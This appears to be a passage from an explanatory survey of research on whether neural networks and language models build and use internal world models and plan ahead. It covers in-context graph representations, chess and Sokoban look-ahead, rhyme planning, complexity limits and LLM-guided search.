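Here hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose apple, sand and math lie on a line in that order, and their activations are single numbers. If these are 0, 2 and 1, the energy is 4 + 1 = 5. If they change to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 1 + 1 = 2. Later studies divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs, which is 6 in both cases, so the normalised energy falls from 0.83 to 0.33. Without this division, a network could reach the minimum energy of 0 by giving every word the same activations.

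The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at choosing a valid neighbour as the next word. The obvious alternative is that the model copies a neighbour that it has already seen next to the current word. On a graph with n words, the chance that a given word has appeared in a context of length l is about

1 − ((n − 1) / n)ˡ

Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly. A model that only copied should improve fastest at the beginning and then level off, so simple copying can't explain the whole curve, though it probably contributes. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) gave models walks that mixed two graphs and found both graphs in the activations at once, in separate directions. Patching late layers almost completely transferred a preference for one graph. They conclude that a model both infers the structure and copies earlier transitions.

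A prompt doesn't easily erase what a model learned in training. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two strongest directions in the activations still showed the usual order, and the next two showed the new ring. But with enough context, the model followed the new order.

### The state that doesn't reach the answer

These results could suggest that a language model builds a new world model whenever a prompt calls for one. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use the map for any task other than continuing the walk.

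The experiments used three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In the *prefilled* condition, the walk began the model's own response, and the model continued it directly. In the *instruction* condition, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models reliably chose a valid next word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition. Their activations matched the hidden graph about equally well in both, and if anything slightly better in the instruction condition. So after a short delay, the models still represented the graph as well but were much less able to use it.

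The second experiment set a new task. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that were two steps apart in one direction on the grid, such as two steps down, and asked for the partner of another word. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, give an example with the names of fruit (they count cucumbers). Part of the walk reads "plum, berry, lime, cherry, fig, cherry, cucumber, berry". The complete walk and the example pairs fit this grid:

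| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prune | plum | tomato | (never visited) |
| pear | berry | cucumber | banana |
| lemon | lime | cherry | fig |
| peach | citrus | apple | strawberry |

In the example pairs, which include lime and fig, lemon and cherry, and berry and banana, the second word is two steps to the right of the first. (The direction's name is arbitrary, since turning the grid changes right into down.) The question is what goes with pear, and the answer is cucumber. The walk never moves from pear to berry, so a model can't find the answer by copying two consecutive steps. It has to use pear's position relative to the other words.

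Lepori and colleagues found that the models did poorly on this task. Accuracy was highest on the four-by-four grid of words, at about 40%, and longer walks didn't help. Some of that accuracy may not have come from using the map. The six example pairs contain 12 of the 16 words and the question contains another, which leaves three. In the fruit example, these are plum, cucumber and the word that the walk never reached. A model that had learned only that answers don't repeat words from the pairs would be right a third of the time by guessing among these three.

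The main problem is carrying the map from the walk to the later parts of the prompt where the model needs it, rather than understanding the rule. Some of the models scored more than 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed every word with its coordinates. But when words from the walk appeared again in the example pairs, their activations matched the grid less well than they had during the walk. For example, the model had placed "pear" on a map while reading the walk, but that position was partly missing when "pear" came up again in the question.

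Lepori and colleagues also tested models that reason in writing before they answer (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5). Some did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually but not always mentioned a grid of the right size, which the researchers accepted even if words were in the wrong places. So these models often failed to recover a usable map in the first place, and written reasoning only partly made up for that. All four date from 2025 and newer models have replaced them, so the collapse on grids is weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

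This is the clearest case so far of a state that a network encodes but hardly uses. The one-layer Othello networks represented the board poorly, and OthelloGPT's last layers represented it well but too late in the network to use it. Here the map is good, and the same model can use it to continue the walk. However, Lepori and colleagues inferred that the map was inert because it could be decoded well but the model's answers were bad. They didn't edit the map to see whether the answers changed.

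### Demonstrations from other worlds

Matsutani and colleagues did edit it, and they also improved the answers by putting complete demonstrations of the task in the prompt before the question. Each demonstration had its own random walk, example pairs and a question with the correct answer, and each placed the words differently on the grid. A model therefore can't copy an answer from the demonstrations and can learn from them only what kind of problem it has to solve.

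They tested nine models from seven families. More demonstrations improved accuracy on all five graph shapes, with diminishing returns. Demonstrations helped even when their graphs had different shapes from the one in the question. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right, despite instructions to answer without an explanation. Demonstrations helped much less if they left out the walks or the example pairs, or gave random answers.

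Some of this improvement doesn't depend on learning a map. When the researchers shuffled the final walk, which destroys most of the information about which items are adjacent, three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters did almost as well as before. The demonstrations had mainly taught them to rule out words that the pairs had already used. The larger commercial models did clearly better with the real walk than with the shuffled one. Among answers that were one of the three remaining words, the share that were correct also rose above the one third expected from guessing. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that elimination accounts for a large part of the gains, but it can't account for all of them.

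To find out what the demonstrations change inside a model, they trained probes to map each word's activations to a point, so that neighbours on the grid ended up close together. The score is the probability that a true pair of neighbours looks closer than a pair that isn't, so guessing would get 0.5. They then erased the probe's directions from the activations at every layer, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they erased the same amount along random directions. These are the results for the smallest Qwen3 model on the four-by-four grid, with damage measured as the fall in the log probability of the correct answer:

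| Measure | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score, layer 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Probe score, layer 36 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Damage from erasing the map | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Damage from erasing random directions | 0.221 | 0.052 |

The map was no easier to decode with demonstrations than without them, but its directions in the last layer changed. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the overlap between its directions with no demonstrations and with 16 was only 0.19. Between 16 and 32 demonstrations, the overlap was 0.88, so the directions seem to stabilize. The arrangement of the words relative to one another hardly changed.

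Without demonstrations, erasing the map did less damage than erasing random directions. Lepori and colleagues' experiments lacked this kind of direct evidence for an inert state. With 16 demonstrations, erasing the map did twice as much damage as erasing random directions. The gap between the two kinds of erasure moved in the same direction in all 15 combinations of Qwen3 model and graph, and the change was statistically significant in 12.

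I am still cautious about saying that the demonstrations make the model rely on its map. In the table, erasing the map did slightly less damage with demonstrations than without them. Across the 15 combinations, that damage grew in eight and shrank in seven, while the damage from random edits shrank in all 15. Demonstrations may make predictions more robust to disturbance in general. If so, it is right to compare the map with a control, and the map became more important relative to other directions. But the effect is small, since a damage of 0.106 means that the correct answer lost about a tenth of its probability. The map's true contribution could be larger, because the erasure was incomplete and a new probe at layer 20 still scored 0.68 afterwards.

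It is also unclear whether the move to new directions causes the improvement. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that later parts of the model can read the map more easily from these directions. Researchers could test this by moving the map there by hand, in a prompt without demonstrations, and checking whether the answers improve. Another result from the same study suggests a more specific explanation. As the number of demonstrations grew, the words in the example pairs matched the grid better, and in the middle and later layers the model's attention shifted from the pairs towards the walk. This is the link that Lepori and colleagues found to be weak. The demonstrations may work mainly by getting the model to look up each word's position again when the word appears in a pair.

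The same approach helped on less artificial tasks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where the hidden world is a rule for transforming coloured grids, showing models solved puzzles with other rules improved their answers. Demonstrations also helped models choose the next action on unfamiliar websites and predict legal Othello moves from a list that didn't mention Othello. These gains are weaker evidence about hidden states. The models solved few ARC-AGI puzzles completely, so the researchers counted correct cells, but copying the input grid gets 51% of cells right on ARC-AGI-1 and 57% on ARC-AGI-2. In Othello, a random choice among the empty squares is legal 41% of the time. Demonstrations also show the format of the answer, and the researchers made no edits in these tasks that could separate that benefit from better use of a hidden state.

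The two studies suggest that whether a representation is deployable or inert depends on the prompt. The same map can help a model predict the next word of a walk but contribute almost nothing when the model answers a question about the walk. It contributes a little more when the prompt includes a few worked examples. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't encoded the relevant state, and it makes sense to try several prompts before concluding that the state can't be elicited. But better answers don't show that a prompt has elicited the state, because the smaller Qwen3 models improved almost as much on shuffled walks, which contained hardly any map to use. Shuffling the walk is a simple control that doesn't require access to the activations.

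## Planning inside the network

A network that uses a map to predict the next step of a walk considers only the current state. Planning also involves future states. In the lamp example, the network would work out whether the lamp would be on after one more press, or after two, and choose an action accordingly.

Deliberation means comparing possible futures before acting. A language model can deliberate in writing, by describing each possible step in its chain of thought. In *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) call this explicit reasoning. They call it implicit reasoning when a model works through several steps in its hidden states and outputs only the answer. Implicit reasoning might follow one sequence of future events or compare several. Evidence that a network tracks the present state doesn't show that it can do either. OthelloGPT tracks the board,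 but its task is to predict legal moves, which depend only on the current position, so it never has to represent a later one.

### What an agent's choices reveal

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can act intelligently without internal representations, because it can keep looking at the world instead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this can't be true of an agent that does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Anyone who can test what such an agent would do can work out the transition probabilities of its environment from its choices.

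The proof makes four assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state. Its *policy*, the rule that gives an action for each history and goal, involves no randomness.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or several such sequences joined by "or". The *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
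- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

To see how the method works, suppose that the lamp's button is worn, so that pressing it when the lamp is off turns the lamp on only 70% of the time. Researchers who don't know this figure give the agent a goal with two alternatives. Either it waits first, and then at most r of its next ten presses on an unlit lamp work, or it presses first, and then more than r of the next ten work. The first action only marks the choice and doesn't count towards the ten. The agent can't affect how often the button works, so the best it can do is choose the more likely alternative.

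If r is 6, the chance that more than six presses work is 65%, so the agent should press first. If r is 7, the chance that at most seven work is 62%, so it should wait. The switch from pressing to waiting shows that the typical number of successes is seven out of ten, so the button's estimated chance of working is 70%. Any button that works between about 65% and 74% of the time would produce the same switch, and goals with more presses narrow this range.

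The researchers never carry out the presses. They read only the agent's first action under each goal, so the estimate must come from information in the agent's policy. This procedure infers a model from goals and actions, which is the reverse of planning, where an agent normally uses a model and a goal to choose actions.

An agent with some failures may choose the less likely alternative when the two are close, which blurs the switch. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

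|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, its choices at depth 101 reveal the button's reliability to within 0.07, and its choices at depth 401 reveal it to within 0.034. An agent that achieved only a tenth of the best possible rate would still reveal the reliability to within about 0.02 if it did so up to depth 10,001. An agent that is competent over long horizons therefore needs an accurate model, even if it often fails.

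Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the first agent's error at depth 101 could be 0.015, which is larger than the probability. The agent could therefore treat the transition as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard.

The bound is useless at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method would do better for agents that look only one step ahead. If the goal is to have the lamp lit at the next moment, the agent should press the button whether it works 70% of the time or 7%. A one-step agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. The proof constructs a one-step agent whose choices are optimal whatever the transition probability is, so nobody could recover the probability from those choices.

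The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth at which the agent did well on average. So the result seems to hold for imperfect agents, at least in a very small environment.

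### Knowing the odds without imagining the outcome

The theorem shows that a policy contains the information in a world model. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table that listed the best action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions without simulating anything. The 0.7 figure for the button comes from comparing the table's entries for different goals, so no single entry would contain it. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg is stricter in this respect, because it requires a simple map from the activations for a single input to the model.

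The theorem also applies only to new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge, including which of two variables causes the other.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent can track a hidden state, because it assumes that the agent observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and allows the agent to act randomly. For the result to cover such an agent, the agent must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because an agent that chose between two opposite alternatives by coin toss would always achieve at least half without revealing anything about its world model.

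This version of the proof works even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals require almost no navigation. After the first action, an agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random until the relevant situation has come up often enough. Only the first choice requires knowledge of the odds, and the agent may never find out that it has reached its goal. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if the agent has to be quick. It also doesn't hold in general if the goals concern only what the agent can observe. The extension therefore gives no reason to think that competent agents must keep track of where they are.

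Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For the worn button, researchers could ask the agent for either three successes in a row or a single failure. Three successes have a chance of 34% and a failure has a chance of 30%, so the agent should go for the successes. If the goal requires four successes instead, their chance drops to 24%, and the agent should go for the failure. If the agent is optimal, researchers can infer from these two choices that the button's reliability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

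Competence at every goal up to some depth is still a strong assumption. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent generally can't achieve this in a world much larger than itself. A realistic agent is competent in parts of its environment and needs an accurate model only of the transitions that matter there. A model recovered from its behaviour may be wrong elsewhere. The taxi networks trained on shortest paths fit this description, since they handled short, direct trips with hardly any map.

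### Five objects and a fixed number of layers

Even if a network has the right information, it may not have enough layers to work out what follows from it. A transformer can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces each token, however long its input is.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses five balls to show where this becomes a problem. A text lists a series of swaps, and the question is where ball 5 ends up. In terms of complexity theory, this task seems to be much harder than the lamp, though it looks like the same task with 120 states instead of two.

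The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, if each unit can count its active inputs and the number of units grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Fixed-depth transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in this class. The same is true of state-space models, although they look better suited to tracking because they update a running state. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of simple two-input units can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Li and colleagues explain in their study of shuffled objects that tracking five objects is NC¹-complete, so a method that solved it could solve every other tracking problem in the class.

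The reason comes from a trick that the computer scientist David Barrington used in the 1980s. Take three objects, ABC, and let P swap the first two and Q swap the last two. Performing P, Q, P, Q gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. If either swap is missing, the two copies of the other cancel, and the objects return to ABC. The final order therefore differs from ABC only if P and Q both happened, which is the logical operation "and".

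To combine more conditions, one can nest the trick by replacing P and Q with whole blocks like this one and running those blocks backwards to undo them. With three objects this fails immediately, because each block only rotates the objects, and two rotations followed by their reverses always cancel. With four objects it fails one level later. Five is the smallest number for which the nesting can continue indefinitely, and a long enough series of rearrangements of five objects can imitate any circuit in NC¹.

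If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no fixed-depth transformer can track five objects through sequences of every length. Merrill and colleagues show that following chess moves, evaluating code and tracking entities in a text can all contain this tracking problem.

Written steps lift the limit because each one becomes input for the next. If a model writes down the order of the balls after every swap, it only has to apply one swap to an order it can read. The number of operations it can do in sequence then grows with the length of the text. This is also why the transformers in Liu and colleagues' experiments could stay accurate on long sequences when they wrote out each state.

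Nobody has yet proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) describes proving strong lower bounds against general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem, and a proof that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰ would supply such a bound. The many results from AI systems since then don't seem to have settled the question. No title in the October list of theoretical computer science papers in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) indicates an answer. In late November, Anthropic released a proof that separates two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, but Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

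The limit on transformers therefore holds only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which has not been proved. If they are the same, circuits of some fixed depth could track five objects, although training might never produce them.

The limit is also less restrictive in practice than it sounds. The doubling method that language models learned for tracking shuffled objects needs ten rounds for 1,000 rearrangements and 20 for a million. Limited depth would rule out very long sequences, but most ordinary texts are far shorter.

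Looking ahead is also harder than tracking past events because the future branches. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves on each turn, there are about 27,000 ways to play the next three moves. A network that doesn't write out its steps has to examine these sequences in parallel, ignore most of them, or choose well without following any.

### Strong chess without search

Conventional chess programs choose moves by search. They play out many lines, evaluate the position at the end of each, and choose the move that leads to the best result against good replies. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues showed that a network can play very well without searching during a game.

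Researchers had Stockfish, a chess program that uses search, score the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion scores. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To play, the transformer scored every legal move in the current position and chose the highest-scoring one. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level.

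In effect, Stockfish ran the simulations in advance, and training compressed their results into a way of judging moves. A person can likewise know that a road is always jammed at five o'clock without imagining the drive. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to such a player, because the player has only one goal and the theorem requires many.

The network had trouble in overwhelmingly winning positions. It could rate several moves as near-certain wins, and because it evaluated each position afresh, it could switch between ways of winning without completing any of them. A player that had settled on one line and remembered it wouldn't have this problem. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move in some of these positions.

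Strong play alone doesn't show that a network simulates the future. But a network with no search program around it could still perform some form of look-ahead in its layers.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero also combines a network with a search program, but researchers can study the network on its own. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes a version of the network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters that receives only the current position. The network has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can edit the activations for a single square.

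*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) uses tactical puzzles that have one best line and are hard to judge without considering later moves. A typical solution might begin with a knight sacrifice. The opponent captures the knight, and a rook then gives checkmate on another square. A player who considered only the immediate effect of the knight's move would have no particular reason to consider the rook's square.

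The researchers replaced the activations for one square at a time with activations from a slightly different position, where the same first move no longer worked. Replacing the activations for the target square of the third move (the rook move in the example) lowered the probability of the correct first move by an unusually large amount. They also found attention heads that carried information from the third move's target square back to the first move's. Blocking that connection made the network less likely to choose the right move. In positions where the network rated a single line as best, a probe could predict its best move two turns later with 92% accuracy.

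The edits show that the network relies on activations at the later move's square and on a path from there to its current decision. However, they mostly made the network worse at choosing the correct move. A test as strong as the Othello edits would change the network's representation of the third move and check whether the network then chose a different first move to suit it.

Jenner and colleagues also limit their claim. They tested look-ahead along one line of play but not whether the network compares lines, which search would require. Their puzzles were unusually complex, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They don't know how the network looks ahead, and they suspect that chess may favour look-ahead more than most domains do.

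The 2025 follow-up found effects from moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, and some evidence that the network considers alternative lines. The results varied a great deal between positions. They suggest a mechanism that is more capable than the original puzzles could show but does not reliably look seven turns ahead.

A network's look-ahead may succeed without determining its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network's middle layers favour the correct move but the final output is a different move. The look-ahead might have failed, or it might have worked and then been overridden by something else. To find out, the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' interventions on these puzzles. If look-ahead was responsible for the small probability that the final output still gave the correct move, disrupting it should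 lower that probability further.

They conclude that look-ahead still operates in these puzzles but learned preferences override it. For example, a correct sacrifice might resemble moves that usually lose. This failure differs from having no plan, but the chosen move alone wouldn't reveal the difference. The same kind of information can determine the move in one position and be overridden in another.

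### Routes for pushing boxes

Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse, requires longer plans. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. The agent is a recurrent network that updates its activations several times before each move and carries them over to the next, so it can keep working on a problem in a way that a single pass through a transformer can't.

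The researchers trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the readings for all the squares map the intended route. This route can extend from a box's current position to its target, with no fixed limit on the number of moves.

This map changes before the agent moves. Parts of a route appear near the boxes and near the targets, grow towards each other, and sometimes disappear when they lead to a dead end. Bush and colleagues compare this to a search that works forwards and backwards at once and handles several boxes in parallel. When they edited the activations to encode a different route, the agent often followed it.

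The agent's use of extra time is separate evidence of planning. If it stands still for a few steps at the start of a level, it can improve its route and solve levels that it would otherwise fail. An agent with only fixed reactions to the current position would have no obvious way to benefit from the delay. During training, the ability to benefit from extra computation before acting appeared at about the same stage as the plans.

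The comparison with search is qualitative, and the agent may not evaluate complete alternatives as a conventional search program does. Still, the agent revises routes before making any move, which is closer to deliberation than what the chess evidence shows, since that evidence mostly concerns one line of play.

The network's design limits where its plans work. In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a similar agent built for levels of 10 × 10 squares. It couldn't take in larger levels until they modified the network, but then it solved some difficult ones. Its planning method could therefore extend to levels larger than those it had trained on, though the rules of the game stayed the same.

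### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models aren't trained on a game with one objective, so evidence of planning in them would be more relevant to deliberation on arbitrary problems. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a small example of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to continue a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

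A model could improvise such a line, writing plausible words until the line was nearly finished and then looking for a rhyme. By then, there might be no rhyming word that fits. Alternatively, it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

The researchers decomposed the activations into features, much as Spies and colleagues did with their maze networks. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", even though it no longer rhymed. Across 25 poems, about 70% of the time, the model ended the line with the word whose feature they had added.

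The edits also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that the line made sense with its new ending. The planned word therefore influenced how the model built the sentence, as well as its choice of the final rhyme. The model planned about seven words ahead.

Two candidate endings were active at once, but the experiment doesn't show that the model worked out what line each would lead to and chose the better one. It may have retrieved words that rhyme with "grab it" and fit the subject, then written a line around the strongest one. The rules of verse also tell the model where the planned word must go, which makes planning much easier. And because the poems were ordinary rhyming couplets, which the model must have seen many times in training, the result doesn't show that it could plan under an unfamiliar constraint.

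### How far the evidence extends

The chess, Sokoban and rhyming experiments show that training can produce look-ahead that nobody designed, and that this look-ahead can affect what a network does. But each network was trained extensively in the domain it was tested on, where looking ahead is often useful. The chess network may have learned how particular tactical patterns unfold, and the language model may have learned how couplets end. Neither would need a general procedure for working out the consequences of any set of rules.

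Researchers could test for such a procedure by describing an unfamiliar game in a prompt, asking the model for a move without letting it write out steps, and looking for later states of that game in the activations. They could then edit one of those states and check whether the chosen move changes as the game's rules imply. None of the experiments discussed here does this. They show hidden look-ahead in a few narrow domains and over limited distances, but not whether it can work on arbitrary problems.

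## Writing the model out: text, programs and search

So far, researchers have found hidden look-ahead only in networks trained extensively in the domain. For an unfamiliar problem, another option is to write down the state, and perhaps the rules, and work out what follows from them.

### A tug-of-war as a program

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) draw on cognitive science to argue for explicit models. They hold that people think by building models of situations and use language to pass information into and out of those models. Infants understand objects and other people's goals before they can speak, and brain imaging shows that the network for processing sentences is separate from those for general reasoning.

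Wong and colleagues propose dividing a machine's work in the same way. A language model translates each sentence into a line of a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and so describes many possible situations at once. A separate inference procedure then runs the program to answer questions. They divide the work this way because translation follows patterns that recur across a huge number of sentences, so a network can learn them once and reuse them. They think that new problems share much less structure, and that solving them takes more than reusing learned patterns.

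Their first example is a tug-of-war tournament. The program contains these assumptions:

- Each player has a strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20.
- Each player has a laziness between 0 and 1, which is the chance of slacking off in any one match.
- A player who slacks off pulls with half strength. A team's pull is the sum of its members' pulls, and the stronger pull wins.

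The state consists of every player's strength and laziness, which nobody can observe directly. A friend then reports that Josh beat Lio, that he beat Alex, and that "even working as a team" Lio and Alex couldn't beat him. The language model turns each report into a condition that the state has to satisfy. In simplified notation, the last one is

condition: not won-against([lio, alex], [josh])

The inference procedure samples players at random and keeps only the worlds that fit all the conditions. Suppose it draws strengths of 62 for Josh, 45 for Lio and 30 for Alex. If nobody slacks off, Josh wins both single matches, but Lio and Alex together pull 75 and beat him. This violates the conditions, so the procedure discards the world. If Lio slacks off in the team match, he and Alex pull only 22.5 + 30 = 52.5, Josh wins, and the procedure keeps the world.

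A question becomes a query. To find out whether a newcomer called Gabe would beat Josh, the program evaluates

query: won-against([gabe], [josh])

in 1,000 worlds that fit the story. The answer was 23.9%, with a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points. When the friend adds that Gabe did in fact beat Josh, the estimate of Gabe's strength depends on what else the friend has said. If Josh is rarely lazy, Gabe must be strong. If Josh often slacks off, the win counts for less. Nobody wrote a rule for this case, which follows from the assumptions about strength and laziness.

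Wong and colleagues don't rule out that language models have implicit models of the same kind. In their preliminary tests, the language models sometimes seemed to approximate the representations and procedures that the program spells out. At other times, especially on more complex examples, the answers conflicted with the researchers' intuitions. They give no figures for this, and the language models they tested date from 2023 or earlier.

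The example also shows what can go wrong with an explicit model. "Even working as a team" suggests that Lio and Alex cooperated well, but the translation leaves this out because the program doesn't represent teamwork. Elsewhere, the language model translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. The answers depend on these thresholds, which are sensible guesses.

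A missing variable can cause worse errors. Suppose players tire during the tournament and Josh loses to Gabe in the fourth round because he is exhausted. The program has no variable for tiredness, so it can explain the result only by laziness or by Gabe's strength. It will probably rate Gabe too highly, even if every step of the inference is correct.

Someone also has to write the program. The researchers wrote the first version by hand. Later, they described the tournament to the language model one sentence at a time, with an unrelated program about diseases as an example, and it produced a program with the same structure. People seldom get such a careful description of a new situation. Wong and colleagues leave open how a system should decide what to include, a version of AI's long-standing frame problem. Their inference procedure is also slow. If each new report ruled out half of the remaining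 worlds, only about one random draw in a million would fit after 20 reports.

### Keeping the state in text

A chain of thought is a simpler way to write out a state, because it needs neither a programming language nor a separate inference procedure. Written steps also lift the limit on depth described in the previous section. But the model has to update the text correctly after every step, and nothing outside the model checks that it does.

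In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) measured how long such a record stays accurate. Their agent called a language model three times per step. One call read a written record of the state and chose an action, another revised the record after seeing the result, and a third checked the action but couldn't change anything. A simulator held the true state, so the researchers could compare the record with it at every step.

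In one task, the agent moved objects between rooms and containers for up to 40 steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when there were five things to keep track of and never when there were 20 or more. A finer scan showed that its success rate dropped at about 14. The drop came at about 19 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

The record usually became inaccurate before the first invalid action. Song and Cai looked at failed runs near the drop, in this task and two others, and noted when the record's recent accuracy fell below half. This happened before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of runs, typically two steps before, and after it in no more than 3%. In Haiku's runs on the object task, the record was 84% accurate three steps before the first invalid action and 39% accurate at that action.

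A gradual build-up of errors can produce a sharp drop, although Song and Cai argue that it would produce a smoother decline and compare the drop to water boiling at a critical temperature. A modest fall in the chance of a correct update, from 99.9% to 95% per step, cuts the chance of 40 correct updates in a row from 96% to 13%. Song and Cai also chose the object task for their main experiments partly because a pilot had shown a sharp drop in it. Their claim that stronger models reach the boundary later fits poorly with GPT-4o-mini reaching it later than GPT-4o.

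The order of events is better evidence, though it doesn't prove that the bad record caused the bad actions. Correcting the record partway through a run would test this directly. The models are small or old, so their limits of 10 to 19 items are weak evidence about the best current models. The simulator tracked the same states without error at every size because ordinary code updated them.

### A language model as the simulator

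A chain of thought usually follows one course of events. To compare several, a system needs a way to predict the outcomes of many different actions. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used a language model to make these predictions inside a conventional search program.

One of their tests was Blocksworld, in which a planner has to rearrange up to five blocks into given stacks. The state is a text description of which block is on which. Given a state and an action such as "pick up the orange block", the language model writes what changes, and the program updates the text. The same language model also helps judge the actions.

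The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the present state, follow the most promising actions to the edge of the tree.
2. Add new actions there, and have the language model predict the state after each.
3. Continue from one of the new states to the end of a possible plan.
4. Use the result to update the value of every action along the path.

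To choose the most promising action a in state s, the program looks for the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q is the value of the action so far, N(s) counts the visits to the state and N(s, a) counts the times the program has tried the action. The second term favours actions tried less often, and w sets how strongly. If w = 1 and the state has nine visits, an action with a value of 0.6 after eight tries scores 0.6 + 0.52 = 1.12, and one with a value of 0.3 after one try scores 0.3 + 1.48 = 1.78. The program tries the second action again, in case the first result was misleading.

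These are the shares of Blocksworld puzzles solved, by the number of actions in the shortest solution:

| Method | 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of ten chains | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, search with 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B, search with 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

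Allowing ten attempts barely improved the chain-of-thought results, so the search must do more than give the model extra chances. In one puzzle, the model using chain of thought began by putting the orange block on the red one, which met one goal but made another impossible. With the search, the model made the same mistake at first, then backtracked and found a plan that worked.

However, the researchers used the rules of Blocksworld to list the valid actions at each state, and they rewarded the search for each goal condition that a state met. The experiment therefore tests whether the language model can predict the effects of valid actions, but not whether it knows which actions are valid. Even with a larger model, Llama-2 70B, search solved only 9% of the puzzles that needed 12 actions when the examples in the prompt gave no hint of the solution's length.

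Search gave a smaller advantage on school mathematics, where the state is the set of values worked out so far and an action is asking the next sub-question. A single chain of thought solved 29.4% of the problems, a majority vote among ten chains solved 46.8%, and a search with ten rounds and pooled answers solved 51.6%. Voting without search therefore achieved more than three quarters of the total improvement over a single chain.

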